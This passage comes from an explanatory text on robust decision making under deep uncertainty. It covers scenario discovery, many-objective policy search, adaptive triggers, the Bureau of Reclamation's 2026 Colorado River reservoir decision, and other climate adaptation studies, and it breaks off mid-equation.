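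If PRIM runs to the end, it produces a box that restricts six inputs and has 100 percent density but only 51 percent coverage. The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing an earlier box with four restrictions: a limited supply of biomass, a high price for the fallback source of biomass, demand that responds weakly to price, and a high cost of making fuel from cellulose. This box has 75 percent coverage, and 67 of its 87 runs are of interest, a density of 77 percent.

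Two checks show whether all four restrictions belong there. The first repeats the search on ten random resamples of the data. Three of the inputs came up every time, and the cost of cellulosic fuel nine times out of ten. The second asks how easily chance could produce each restriction. Without the limit on cellulosic cost, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68, or about 72 percent, are of interest. If 87 runs each had a 72 percent chance of being of interest, 67 or more of them would be about 16 percent of the time. That is weak evidence, so the tutorial drops the restriction. Coverage rises slightly to 76 percent, density falls to 72, and the scenario is one condition shorter. (Analysts call this figure a quasi-p-value. It is too favourable to be a true p-value, since PRIM has already picked the best of many possible slices.)

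The two checks didn't quite agree. An input that reappears in nine out of ten resamples looks fairly reliable, but resamples of the same data share most of its chance patterns, so it is also worth testing the box on new model runs.

The tutorial then looks for a second box to explain the 21 remaining cases of interest but finds none that meets its criteria. CART divides the same data into eight regions. The best two together cover 83 percent of the cases of interest, but with a density of only 57 percent.

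The results also depend on where the runs fall in the space of possible futures. Suppose the town had used only storm heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres. The analysts would know that C can fail at 3 metres and never fails at 2, but not at what height between them it starts to fail. Bonham recommends spreading the runs evenly through the space, and notes that samples based on climate projections often contain too few harsh futures to locate the boundary well. Once analysts know roughly where a box is, they can also add runs near its edges.

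When each simulation run is slow, analysts may not have time to do enough of them. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) proposes fitting a statistical model to the available runs, using it to label many new points as passes or failures, and running PRIM on those points. In experiments, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. But PRIM then describes the statistical model, so any error in that model can end up in the box it finds.

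The results also depend on the threshold for failure. If the town could tolerate water up to 20 centimetres above the wall, the number of failures would drop from 200 to about 113, and the box would shift towards higher seas and storms. Analysts should at least repeat the search with another threshold. They can also fit a regression to the water depth and choose a threshold later.

### Adding a hedge

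The simplest way to improve a policy is to look at the box and think of a remedy. The town's failures combine a high sea with a high storm, so an engineer might suggest raising the top of the wall by 30 centimetres, to 3.5 metres. The analysts test the new wall in the same 1,000 states, and it fails in about 78 instead of 200. However, the town pays for the extra height in every future, including those where C would have held anyway. Analysts also need to search the new results for failures, because a remedy can cause new problems. A higher wall might trap rainwater, for example. The council can then compare the policies by judging which set of failure conditions is more likely.

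### Searching for policies by computer

People can think of only so many remedies, especially when a policy consists of dozens of numbers, such as how much water to release from a reservoir at each water level. Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM), which Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for policies. The algorithm simulates a batch of random policies, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them to make new policies, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because there are several objectives, a policy counts as "better" if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and superior on one. The result is a set of policies with different trade-offs, which the analysts then test across the whole ensemble.

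The search evaluates policies in a single reference state, usually a best estimate. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, argue that this can miss policies that are slightly worse in the reference state but much more robust. In the town's five-state table from the previous section, if state 3 is the reference and net benefit is the only objective, the search returns A, which yields 80 million, and the council never sees C. Real searches return dozens of policies because they have several objectives, so they are less likely to miss every compromise, but they still can.

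One answer is to repeat the search in several states, which is known as multi-scenario MORDM. Abigail Watson and Kasprzyk took the extra states from the region where the first set of policies failed. Eker and Kwakkel considered this choice too subjective and worried that it would produce only severe cases that resembled each other. They first keep the states in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range. From these they choose the group of states with the highest diversity,

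$$D = (1-w)\,\min d_{jk} + w\,\operatorname{mean} d_{jk}$$

where $d_{jk}$ is the distance between the outcomes in states $j$ and $k$, and $w$ is the weight on the average distance. The minimum is there to prevent the group from containing two near-duplicates. On the lake problem, the extra searches produced more robust policies and a wider variety of trade-offs than the reference state alone.

Even this can miss a compromise policy. If the town searched in states 3 and 5, it would find A and B but not C, which is best only in state 4. Many-objective robust optimisation (MORO) avoids the problem by simulating every candidate policy in a set of states and searching directly for a good robustness score. But the analysts must choose the score before they see any results, even though each of the town's three policies is best on only some scores.

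### The Delft comparison

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared the three kinds of search at Delft University of Technology, again using the lake problem. In their version, the amount of pollution in the lake, $X$, changes each year according to

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t$$

Here $a_t$ is what the town releases and $Y_t$ is the random natural inflow. The fraction is pollution that returns from the sediment, and $bX_t$ is what the lake clears by itself. Above a critical level, the sediment returns pollution faster than the lake can clear it, and the lake can't recover unaided. The deep uncertainties are $b$, $q$, the mean and spread of the natural inflow, and the discount rate. The four objectives are a low peak in pollution, a high economic return, few years above the critical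 level, and few abrupt changes in releases.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel searched for three kinds of policy. One was a fixed schedule of releases, and the other two were rules that set releases according to the state of the lake, either every year or every ten years. MORDM searched in one reference state and multi-scenario MORDM in five. MORO scored each candidate by its satisficing share over 50 states, separately for each objective. The researchers then tested all the resulting policies in 10,000 states, using the same kind of score, and pooled the results. This is how many policies from each search survived, meaning that no other policy in the pool was at least as good on all four scores and better on one:

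| Kind of policy | MORDM | Multi-scenario MORDM | MORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 1 of 90 | 25 of 291 | 7 of 7 |
| Rule applied every ten years | 2 of 48 | 26 of 113 | 6 of 6 |
| Rule applied every year | 6 of 110 | 58 of 209 | 22 of 22 |

Every policy that MORO found survived, while very few of those found by searching in one state did. MORO had an advantage because its search used the same kind of score as the test. The difference might be smaller for a council that cared about regret. Multi-scenario MORDM produced the largest number of surviving policies, and for the ten-year rule it protected the lake better than MORO did. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think MORO's 50 states were probably too mild as a group and led it to exploit the lake too heavily.

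Robust policies usually did worse in any single state. The researchers measured this by hypervolume, a number that increases as a set of policies gets better and more varied. For fixed schedules in the original reference state, hypervolume was 0.28 for MORDM, 0.27 for multi-scenario MORDM and 0.05 for MORO. But in one of the other four states used in the search for fixed schedules, MORO had the highest hypervolume.

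The methods also differ greatly in how much computing they need. One complete search for a fixed schedule took 500,000 evaluations of the lake model with MORDM, 2.5 million with multi-scenario MORDM and 15 million with MORO. A search for either kind of rule took 100,000, 500,000 and 5 million evaluations, respectively. The lake model is extremely fast, but with a flood model that takes a second per run, the three searches for a fixed schedule would take one computer about six days, a month and nearly six months.

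Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend multi-scenario MORDM in general, and MORO only for fixed policies where robustness clearly matters most. This seems reasonable because multi-scenario MORDM needs less computation, but the evidence comes from one small lake problem in which, unusually, all the policies fail under much the same conditions. States that are hard for the first set of policies are therefore hard for the others too. A sea wall and a plan to relocate the seafront would fail under different conditions, so searching in the states where the wall fails could lead to policies with a different weakness.

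### Policies that change course

Policies that respond to events also did better in the lake experiment. In the 10,000-state test, MORO's hypervolume was 0.06 for fixed schedules, 0.12 for the ten-year rule and 0.19 for the annual rule. The pattern was the same with multi-scenario MORDM, but with ordinary MORDM the ten-year rule did worse than the fixed schedule.

The coastal town could make its plan adaptive by building C now on foundations wide enough for a higher wall, and raising it only if the sea reaches a set level. Planners call the quantity they watch a signpost and the value that prompts action a trigger. Kwakkel and Haasnoot distinguish this from reviewing a plan every five years. The town decides in advance what it will do and what will prompt it, but not when it will act.

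They describe two ways to build such a plan. The first is a main plan with a list of contingency actions, each with its own trigger. The second is an adaptation pathway, a sequence of actions with no main plan. Each action lasts until its tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the objectives, and the town must have the next one in place by then. A pathway for the town might begin with C, continue with a higher wall, and end with moving the seafront inland. Analysts can use scenario discovery to locate the tipping points. For C, with a 2.5-metre storm, the tipping point is a rise of 0.7 metres.

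Analysts can test an adaptive policy in the ensemble like any other, except that each state of the world needs a path for the sea level, not just a final value. Each year the model updates the sea level and compares it with the trigger. Once the sea reaches the trigger, the model adds the cost of the work to the town's costs and raises the wall after the construction time. Any flood during construction counts against the policy.

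A signal comes too late if the sea reaches the tipping point before the work is finished. If the sea rises by $v$ metres a year and the work takes $L$ years, the trigger has to satisfy

$$\text{trigger} \le \text{tipping point} - vL$$

With ten years for planning and construction and a rise of 2 centimetres a year, the town must start by the time the sea has risen 0.5 metres. If it waits until 0.6, the wall will be too low for five years. An early trigger has a cost as well, because the town may raise the wall when the sea would have stopped short of 0.7 metres. If the total rise is uniform between 0.2 and 1.0 metres, the choice looks like this:

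| Trigger | Futures in which the town raises the wall | Futures in which it didn't need to | Fastest rise it can keep up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 87.5% | 50% | 4 cm a year |
| 0.5 m | 62.5% | 25% | 2 cm a year |
| 0.6 m | 50% | 12.5% | 1 cm a year |

Measurement adds to the delay. The sea level at a tide gauge varies from year to year, so the town would be wise to use an average. But if the sea is rising steadily, the average of the last ten annual readings lags the current level by four and a half years. At 2 centimetres a year, the sea will already have risen 0.59 metres when the average reaches 0.5, so a trigger that would have left just enough time to act is reached four and a half years too late. Planners can set the trigger well ahead of the danger to allow for this. In an illustration from Bonham, a river system suffers unacceptable shortages when average inflow falls below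 80 percent of its historical level, so its managers act at 90 percent.

Triggers are difficult to set by hand when a plan has several signposts and actions. Researchers have used MORO to choose them for energy and climate adaptation plans. Analysts can also run scenario discovery on the cases where the adaptive policy fails. In the town, it would probably fail when the sea rises fast and construction is slow, so construction time should be one of the uncertain inputs. A trigger based on the average sea level cannot warn of an exceptional storm next winter, so the wall has to withstand such a storm at its present height.

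Bartholomew and Kwakkel caution that test problems like the lake, where the town can act at every step, leave out budget limits and the years between a decision and a finished structure. A simulated council always raises the wall when the sea reaches the trigger, but a real one may have no money that year. The analysts could allow for this by including states in which the work starts ten years late or never starts.

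## The Colorado River decision of 2026

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam further downstream. The operating rules for both date from 2007 and expire in 2026, so the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had to replace them. It tested the options with DMDU methods and published the results in a draft environmental impact statement in January 2026 and a final one on July 31. US law requires such a statement before a major federal decision that affects the environment.

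By July, after the lowest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held about 12.5 million acre-feet (maf), according to *Purpose and Need* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), the first chapter of the final statement. (One maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.) They had not held so little since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The Bureau can keep more water in Lake Mead by cutting deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada, which normally receive 7.5 maf a year. It can keep more in Lake Powell by releasing less, but then less reaches Lake Mead. The seven states had negotiated for four years without agreeing on how to share the losses.

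### Why the Bureau set aside risk percentages

In earlier planning, the Bureau simulated the reservoirs under a set of possible river flows and counted how often something went wrong. If Lake Powell fell below 3,490 feet above sea level in 20 of 100 flow sequences, the risk was 20 percent. Below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and may not reliably release enough water for users downstream.

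The percentage depends on which flows go into the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Powell falls too low in 10 percent of sequences that resemble the past 30 years, and in 50 percent of sequences in which the river keeps drying. *DMDU Overview and Approach* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), an appendix to the draft, notes that scientists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to such sets. That makes it hard to trust either figure or to decide whether the risk is low enough. Planners may overlook serious dangers if the set is too mild, or impose unnecessary cuts if it is too harsh.

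The Bureau wrote more bluntly in the executive summary of the final statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), that earlier risk projections "did not convey the actual risks facing the system". It partly blamed those projections for how poorly prepared the basin was when the drought came. It had invested in research on better predictions since 2004, with only limited improvement.

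The Bureau first used DMDU in its long-term planning in the 2012 Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study, conducted with RAND. It later funded research on the two reservoirs, including the comparison of Lake Mead policies by Bonham and colleagues. The 2026 statement was the first in the basin to use the approach for an actual decision affecting many resources. The draft contained more than 100 analyses of robustness and failure conditions, on 17 subjects from fish to electricity.

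The Bureau also put a version of the analysis online so that anyone could design and test operating rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 sets of rules. According to the Bureau, the tool played a major role in shaping one of the draft's alternatives and helped federal agencies set the performance goals behind another.

The new robustness score is calculated in the same way as the old risk figure, as a percentage of simulated futures. The Bureau says the difference is that the futures cover a much broader range and that it uses the score to rank alternatives, not to predict how likely they are to succeed. But in the final table of results it describes the score as if it were a risk figure, explaining that the higher the score, "the more likely Lake Powell will remain above the minimum power pool".

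### The 400 flow sequences

The draft used 400 sequences of yearly river flow from five sources, which the Bureau describes in another appendix, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026):

| Source | Sequences used | Origin of the flows |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | 36 | Recorded flows from 1988 to 2023, resampled |
| CMIP5-LOCA | 64 | Climate model projections, half with moderate and half with high emissions |
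| Drying with Variability | 100 | Past flows, adjusted for a continuing decline and larger swings |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | 50 of 100 | Reconstructed flows from a drought in 1576–1600, in random order |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | 150 of 5,600 | Older climate projections, arranged in wet and dry patterns from the distant past |

The final statement also uses 400 sequences. In the draft, their median flow from 2027 to 2060 was 13.0 maf a year. The river averaged 14.6 maf from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 from 2000 on. At least half the sequences contain a ten-year drought worse than any on record.

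Because the Bureau pools the sources, an alternative's overall score is a weighted average of its scores in the five groups, with weights of 9, 16, 25, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. The weights follow from the number of sequences the Bureau had in the first three groups and the number it took from the other two to fill gaps, not from anyone's view of which group is most plausible. Quinn and colleagues had advised planners on the Upper Colorado to work with several competing hypotheses, but a single pooled score doesn't show how an alternative does under each of them.

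To fill the gaps, the Bureau used the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which looks for sequences unlike those already in the sample:

1. Describe every sequence by 13 statistics, such as its driest year, its wettest decade and its long-term average.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the most similar sequence already chosen.
3. Add the candidate for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat until the sample is complete.

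Suppose the sample contains sequences that average 10, 12 and 15 maf, and the candidates average 11, 13.2 and 19. Their distances from the nearest chosen sequence are 1, 1.2 and 4, so the algorithm adds the one that averages 19. With 13 statistics, distance is more complicated, because many of them measure nearly the same thing. A sequence with a very dry decade usually has a dry 20-year period too. The Bureau allowed for this by using the Mahalanobis distance,

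$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y)}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two lists of statistics and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Two differences that usually occur together then count for less than two independent ones.

The method covers a wide range with few simulations, but it over-represents unusual sequences. The number of sequences in each part of the range is therefore a poor measure of how common such flows are, even in the source they came from.

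### The wet sequences that the Bureau removed

Before choosing the last 150 sequences, the Bureau removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates for being too wet. It removed a sequence if its wettest year, its wettest two or five years, or its average from 2027 to 2056 reached the highest value in three of the other sources. For the 2027 to 2056 average, the limit was 16.47 maf a year. The Bureau considered these high flows dubious and didn't want them to make the ensemble wetter.

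Removing the very wet sequences lowers the scores for goals that fail in droughts and raises them for goals that fail in wet years, such as avoiding use of the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam. To illustrate the first effect, suppose that very wet sequences would otherwise have taken 30 of the 400 places, that Lake Powell stays high enough in all 30, and that the sequences that took their places were typical of the rest. An alternative that scores 35 percent without the wet sequences would score about 40 percent with them, while one that scores 94 percent would gain less than half a point. The removal therefore widens the gap between weak and strong alternatives, but in this example it can't change their order.

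The removal is defensible for a study of drought, since the river has averaged far less than 16.47 maf in recent decades. But the Bureau did not set matching limits on dry sequences or apply its existing limits to the newer climate projections, which supply most of the ensemble's wettest years. It had to judge which futures were plausible enough to include, although it had set out to avoid saying how likely they were.

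The draft combined each flow sequence with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which made 1,200 futures per alternative. By July the reservoirs were so low that the Bureau kept only the "Dry" starting level, leaving 400 futures. A lower start gives Lake Powell less room to fall, so scores in the draft and the final statement are not directly comparable.

### The score and the search for failures

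The Bureau used the satisficing share, the percentage of futures in which an alternative meets a goal. Each goal has four parts: a quantity, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. For Lake Powell, the goal is a monthly elevation above 3,500 feet in 100 percent of months. This threshold includes a ten-foot buffer above the level at which power generation stops.

This goal is strict because an alternative fails in a future if the lake is at or below 3,500 feet in even one of the 156 months from 2027 through 2039, and one such month counts the same as 156. The Bureau chose this pass-or-fail score partly because experts on each subject could set their own goals, and partly because it could use the same results directly in the search for the conditions under which alternatives fail.

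For that search, it used PRIM, the trimming algorithm from the previous section, but with only one variable at a time. In the draft, it went like this:

1. Calculate 15 flow statistics for every future, such as the average flow in its driest ten years.
2. For each statistic and alternative, find the cut-off at which about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side meet the goal.
3. Choose the statistic that, on average across the alternatives, best predicts failure.

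Suppose 500 of the 1,200 futures have no ten-year drought drier than 11.9 maf a year, and Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 450 of them, or 90 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 11.6 would add another 100 futures. If half of those were failures, the success rate would fall to 500 out of 600, or 83 percent, so the cut-off stays at 11.9. These counts are invented, but 11.9 is the Bureau's published figure for Supply Driven, an alternative that ties releases from Lake Powell to the river's recent flow.

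The Bureau compared this cut-off with the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, which averaged 11.8 maf. If such a drought came again, Supply Driven would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet. The Bureau concluded that this can reasonably be expected unless the future is wetter than recent years. People who disagree about the climate can judge this risk by considering only whether the recent drought could return.

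The margin is only 0.1 maf, or less than 1 percent. The 90 percent rule controls how often the alternative succeeds above the cut-off, but doesn't guarantee that it nearly always fails below it. Although the Bureau says the finding doesn't require any one set of flows to be correct, the cut-off depends somewhat on the sample. If the invented example had 50 more very wet futures on the safe side, and Powell stayed high enough in all of them, the success rate there would rise to 91 percent and the cut-off could move lower.

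### The final results

The draft compared five alternatives, and the Bureau added a sixth, its Preferred Alternative, in the final statement. The Preferred Alternative is a framework for writing operating rules later, so the Bureau had to invent a specific version to simulate, which it called the Representative Preferred Alternative. These are the final scores for 2027–2039, with the largest planned cut in yearly deliveries from Lake Mead, including assumed cuts to Mexico:

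| Alternative | Powell always above 3,500 ft | Mead always above 975 ft | Largest planned cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 0.6 maf |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 1.48 maf |
| Supply Driven, cuts by priority | 35% | 69% | 2.1 maf |
| Supply Driven, cuts pro rata | 35% | **81%** | 2.1 maf |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 3.0 maf |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | **94%** | 77% | 4.0 maf |
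| Representative Preferred | 58% | 72% | 3.6 maf |

(At 950 feet, Hoover Dam stops generating electricity. Under the priority system, the holders of newer water rights lose water first, while pro rata cuts spread the loss in proportion.)

Maximum Operational Flexibility ranks first for Lake Powell and second for Lake Mead, but it requires large cuts from water users, starting when the river's reservoirs are still 80 percent full. When Powell falls to 3,510 feet, Glen Canyon Dam releases only as much water as flows into the lake. The Representative Preferred Alternative has almost as large a maximum cut but does much worse at Powell. Cuts in deliveries from Mead don't directly keep water in Powell, whose level depends more on how much the Bureau releases from Glen Canyon Dam.

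Holding back water in Powell also raises a legal problem. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 forbids the four upstream states to deplete the river's flow at Lee Ferry, just below the dam, to less than 75 maf over any ten-year period. In the driest futures, the median ten-year flow there is 70.6 maf under Enhanced Coordination, 72.4 under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 73.9 under the Representative Preferred Alternative. The states disagree about what the compact requires when drought rather than water use causes the shortfall.

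The Bureau also searched for new failure conditions, now using the average flow from 2027 to 2036. The third column below gives the number of ten-year periods since 1906, out of 111, that were at least as dry as the threshold for Powell:

| Alternative | Powell likely to fall below 3,500 ft | Past periods this dry | Mead likely to fall below 975 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 19.6 maf or less | 111 | 14.5 maf or less |
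| Basic Coordination | 11.9 | 1 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven, priority | 12.5 | 9 | 11.1 |
| Supply Driven, pro rata | 12.5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 9.3 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 8.1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Representative Preferred | 10.1 | 0 | 10.0 |

The draft's figure of 11.9 maf for Supply Driven is for the worst ten-year drought in a future, whereas the final figure of 12.5 maf is for the first ten years, with the reservoirs already low. Because the two figures cover different periods, the final one is not a correction of the draft's.

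The Bureau seems to go too far in calling the Representative Preferred Alternative "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" in those ten years because no decade on record has averaged as little as 10.1 maf. The alternative fails at Powell in 42 percent of futures, but fewer than a quarter of the sequences in the draft's ensemble averaged 10.1 maf or less between 2027 and 2039. If the final ensemble is similar, many of the failures must happen in wetter futures. The scores cover three more years than the thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Basic Coordination also scores worse than Supply Driven at Powell, even though its threshold suggests that it can withstand a drier decade. The thresholds probably show the flows at which failure becomes very likely, so an alternative can still fail at Powell when flows are higher.

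The Bureau estimates that 2017–2026 will be the driest ten years on record, at about 11.5 maf. That would narrow the gap between the record low and the 10.1 maf threshold from 1.7 to 1.4 maf.

*Description of Alternatives* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), the second chapter of the final statement, divides the drier futures into four groups by average flow. This is more informative than one pooled score because readers can concentrate on the conditions they expect. The best argument for the Representative Preferred Alternative is that when the river flows at 11 to 12 maf, close to its average in the driest decade, it protects both lakes about as well as the most protective alternatives, with average cuts similar to Supply Driven's.

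In futures below 10 maf, no alternative does well at both lakes. Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 87 percent of months under Maximum Operational Flexibility, 72 percent under Enhanced Coordination, 62 percent under the Representative Preferred Alternative, 35 percent under Supply Driven and 20 percent under Basic Coordination. Even under the three alternatives that cut deliveries most, Mead is below 975 feet in 49 percent of months (Representative Preferred Alternative), 56 percent (Maximum Operational Flexibility) and 59 percent (Enhanced Coordination). That order is puzzling, because the Bureau ranks the Representative Preferred Alternative behind the other two for Mead's median level in these futures.

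### Comments on the draft

The Bureau received 18,153 submissions on the draft, of which more than 17,000 used one of 23 form letters, some with added text. Among the others was a letter from six scholars of the river, including Castle and Fleck, who were "especially impressed" by the analysis of deep uncertainty. They called it a novel effort to show the public how policies might perform when future flows are imperfectly known. They also stressed how little water was left, less than 15 maf in the two reservoirs combined.

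Some readers treated the results as grounds for choosing particular alternatives. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took the draft's DMDU data to suggest that Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility would reduce the risks to protected species and stabilise the system. The *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter* asked the Bureau to build a new alternative from the elements that "the analysis shows actually work", rather than pick an existing one. This is close to the revision step in RDM.

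Water agencies focused more on who would bear the consequences. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California (2026), which supplies cities, wanted a stronger analytical foundation and full disclosure of the effects on all users, especially large urban suppliers. This is a fair demand, because a score for Lake Mead's level doesn't show which cities or farms would lose water to maintain it. Metropolitan also noted that the draft had no preferred alternative, and reserved the right to comment again once there was one.

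The Imperial Irrigation District, a farming district in California, judged each alternative by whether it complied with the "Law of the River", the compacts, court rulings and statutes that divide up the water. A high robustness score doesn't show that an alternative complies. Upstream, the Colorado River District, in its *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026), also insisted on compliance with that law, but it wanted the Bureau to put "hydrologic reality" ahead of predictability for users in the Lower Basin. The two districts could therefore disagree about what to do even if both accepted every number in the analysis.

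The Bureau grouped the substantive comments by theme and answered them in Appendix R of the final statement. It also listed the main changes it had made after public input and further talks with the states and other parties. It dropped the two higher starting levels, put more emphasis on the first ten years, and described its DMDU methods and their uncertainty more clearly. It added the Preferred Alternative, drawing on proposals from the states and input from tribes.

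Because it was added so late, the public could not comment on it in the draft. The State of Arizona (2026) objected to several aspects of the Preferred Alternative in a letter of August 10, before the government made its decision.

### The decision and what has happened since

On August 21, 2026, the Department of the Interior, the Bureau's parent department, adopted a ten-year framework that follows the Preferred Alternative. According to *Future Colorado River Operations* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026), the framework runs through 2036, and the Bureau expects to issue operating guidelines for two years at a time unless an agreement provides for longer ones. The department also issued the first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028.

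Under the final statement's limits for these guidelines, the Bureau may cut deliveries to the three downstream states by up to 3.0 million acre-feet (maf) a year and release between 5.0 and 12.0 maf a year from Lake Powell. If it expects Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Mead below 1,000 feet, it will consult the parties about doing more.

The analysis probably influenced these limits. In the driest futures, only the alternatives with planned cuts of at least 3.0 maf did much to prevent the sudden, very large losses that occur when Mead is almost too low to release water. A limit near the 1.48 maf of Basic Coordination would have ruled out cuts of that size. The Bureau says it chose the limits to balance the trade-offs in its results. But it doesn't say how much extra protection for Powell would justify a given loss of water, so no one can recalculate the choice from the scores.

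Politics seems to explain the form of the decision better. The Bureau had originally intended to adopt rules for about 20 years, and it attributes the change to the states' failure to agree and to uncertainty about the future. In May 2026, the three downstream states had proposed two-year rules as a bridge to a longer agreement. The Bureau says it chose the two-year interval because the river is dry and the reservoirs are low. That is sensible, but the Bureau did not report testing two-year rules against, say, five-year rules across the 400 futures.

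The scores of the Representative Preferred Alternative apply only to that alternative, not to the framework as a whole. The rules of the No Action alternative, with cuts of at most 0.6 maf and a usual release of 8.23 maf, also fit within the framework's numerical limits, but they kept Powell high enough in only 4 percent of futures. The framework's principle that the Bureau must protect the dams would probably exclude such weak rules, but the framework sets no minimum robustness score for future guidelines. Before issuing each set of guidelines, the Bureau will check only that the likely effects fall within the range it has already analysed.

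In the simulation, releases from Lake Powell fell automatically, to as little as 5.0 maf a year, whenever the lake was about to drop below 3,500 feet. Under the actual framework, a forecast of such a drop leads to a consultation. The consultation can take unforeseen circumstances into account, but it can also delay action, and the simulated results don't include the harm from a long delay. The framework is therefore closer to a regular review than to an adaptive plan with fixed triggers.

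For 2027 and 2028, the final statement assumed that the parties would share cuts of up to 1.5 maf a year as the downstream states had proposed. At the maximum, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, with an assumed 250,000 for Mexico. Larger cuts would follow the priority of water rights.

Lake Powell and Lake Mead fell to record lows in August 2026, the month of the decision. The department set an October 1 deadline for putting the first guidelines into effect. Under its example schedule, the Bureau would begin reviewing them in October 2027, take joint recommendations until May 2028 and issue the next set that July.

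## Other uses in climate policy

Most studies that apply RDM to climate adaptation concern water, according to the MEDIATION Project's *Robust Decision Making*, a guide for European planners. The method suits decisions that depend on rainfall because climate models often differ even on whether a region will become wetter or drier. Researchers have also used RDM to study how fast the world should cut its emissions and whether to do so with taxes, subsidies or both.

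### Three water plans

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale in a part of southern California where towns were quickly replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan, which ran to 2030, called for 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures. These differed in climate, water demand, the effect of climate change on imported supplies, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers, the success of the agency's programmes, and costs.

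The score was based on whether the plan performed well enough, a criterion called satisficing. For each future, the analysts added the cost of carrying out the plan to the cost of any shortages. The agency counted the plan as a failure in that future if the total was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The analysts traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: at least 10 percent less precipitation, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imports. Lempert and colleagues say the plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 60 percent. If the plan failed only when all three occurred, they must have occurred together in at least 60 percent of the sample. If they were independent and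 equally common, each would have to hold in about 84 percent of it. Either the sample was weighted heavily towards unfavourable futures, or the three conditions do not explain many of the failures.

RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a set threshold. Adding only these reviews to the 2005 plan cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded its recycling and its underground storage of surplus water for dry years. That plan had 25 failures.

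So the reviews accounted for nearly all of the reduction in failures, and the extra measures prevented only about five more. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the reviews, because the fixed plan in the simulation stayed the same for 25 years however badly things went, whereas water agencies generally update their long-range plans every few years.

In a second, simpler case, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme (2007) tested the existing 25-year water plan for East Suffolk and Essex, one of the driest parts of England. They measured headroom, the surplus of available water over demand, which had to stay above a target. They varied emissions, the sensitivity of the climate, the regional response to warming and several other climate inputs, but mostly one at a time. The regional response to warming was the largest source of uncertainty. The plan met its target, mainly because its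 designers had already used one of the drier climate models of the day. This result supported keeping the plan, but when Dessai and Hulme combined several unfavourable assumptions, they found that extreme conditions would require more investment.

Varying one input at a time can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose the coastal town starts from a 0.6-metre rise in the sea and a storm that adds 2.0 metres, and the top of its moderate wall is at 3.2 metres. The wall holds if only the rise increases, to 1.0 metres, or only the storm, to 2.5 metres. If both increase, the water reaches 3.5 metres and the town floods.

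*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert 2017) describes a third case, the 2012 Colorado River study, which covered the whole basin. The study ran the Bureau of Reclamation's models through 24,000 futures that combined climate projections, levels of demand, and assumptions about how politicians would respond to a crisis. The analysts used two quantities to describe the danger, the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight years. They grouped the futures into four scenarios by how large a response they required. Current management was enough in the mildest scenario, but in the most severe the basin might need what the study called transformative policies.

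They then worked out which beliefs about these scenarios would favour each strategy. The study ended without a set of rules for the reservoirs, and the Bureau chose one in 2026 using a different ensemble.

### Taxes and subsidies for clean technology

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) examines when it makes sense to combine a carbon tax with a technology subsidy. In theory, the tax alone should cut emissions efficiently, because it makes emitters pay for the damage they cause and lets them find the cheapest way to avoid it, whereas a subsidy can pay people to adopt technology that isn't worth its cost.

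They built an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision makers instead of one average one. Each agent chooses among high-emission energy such as coal, medium-emission energy such as natural gas, and low-emission energy such as renewables or new nuclear power. Leaving out some subscripts, an agent's estimate of how well a technology will serve it is

$$U = P^{\alpha} C^{\alpha-1} - \lambda\,(V_P + V_C)$$

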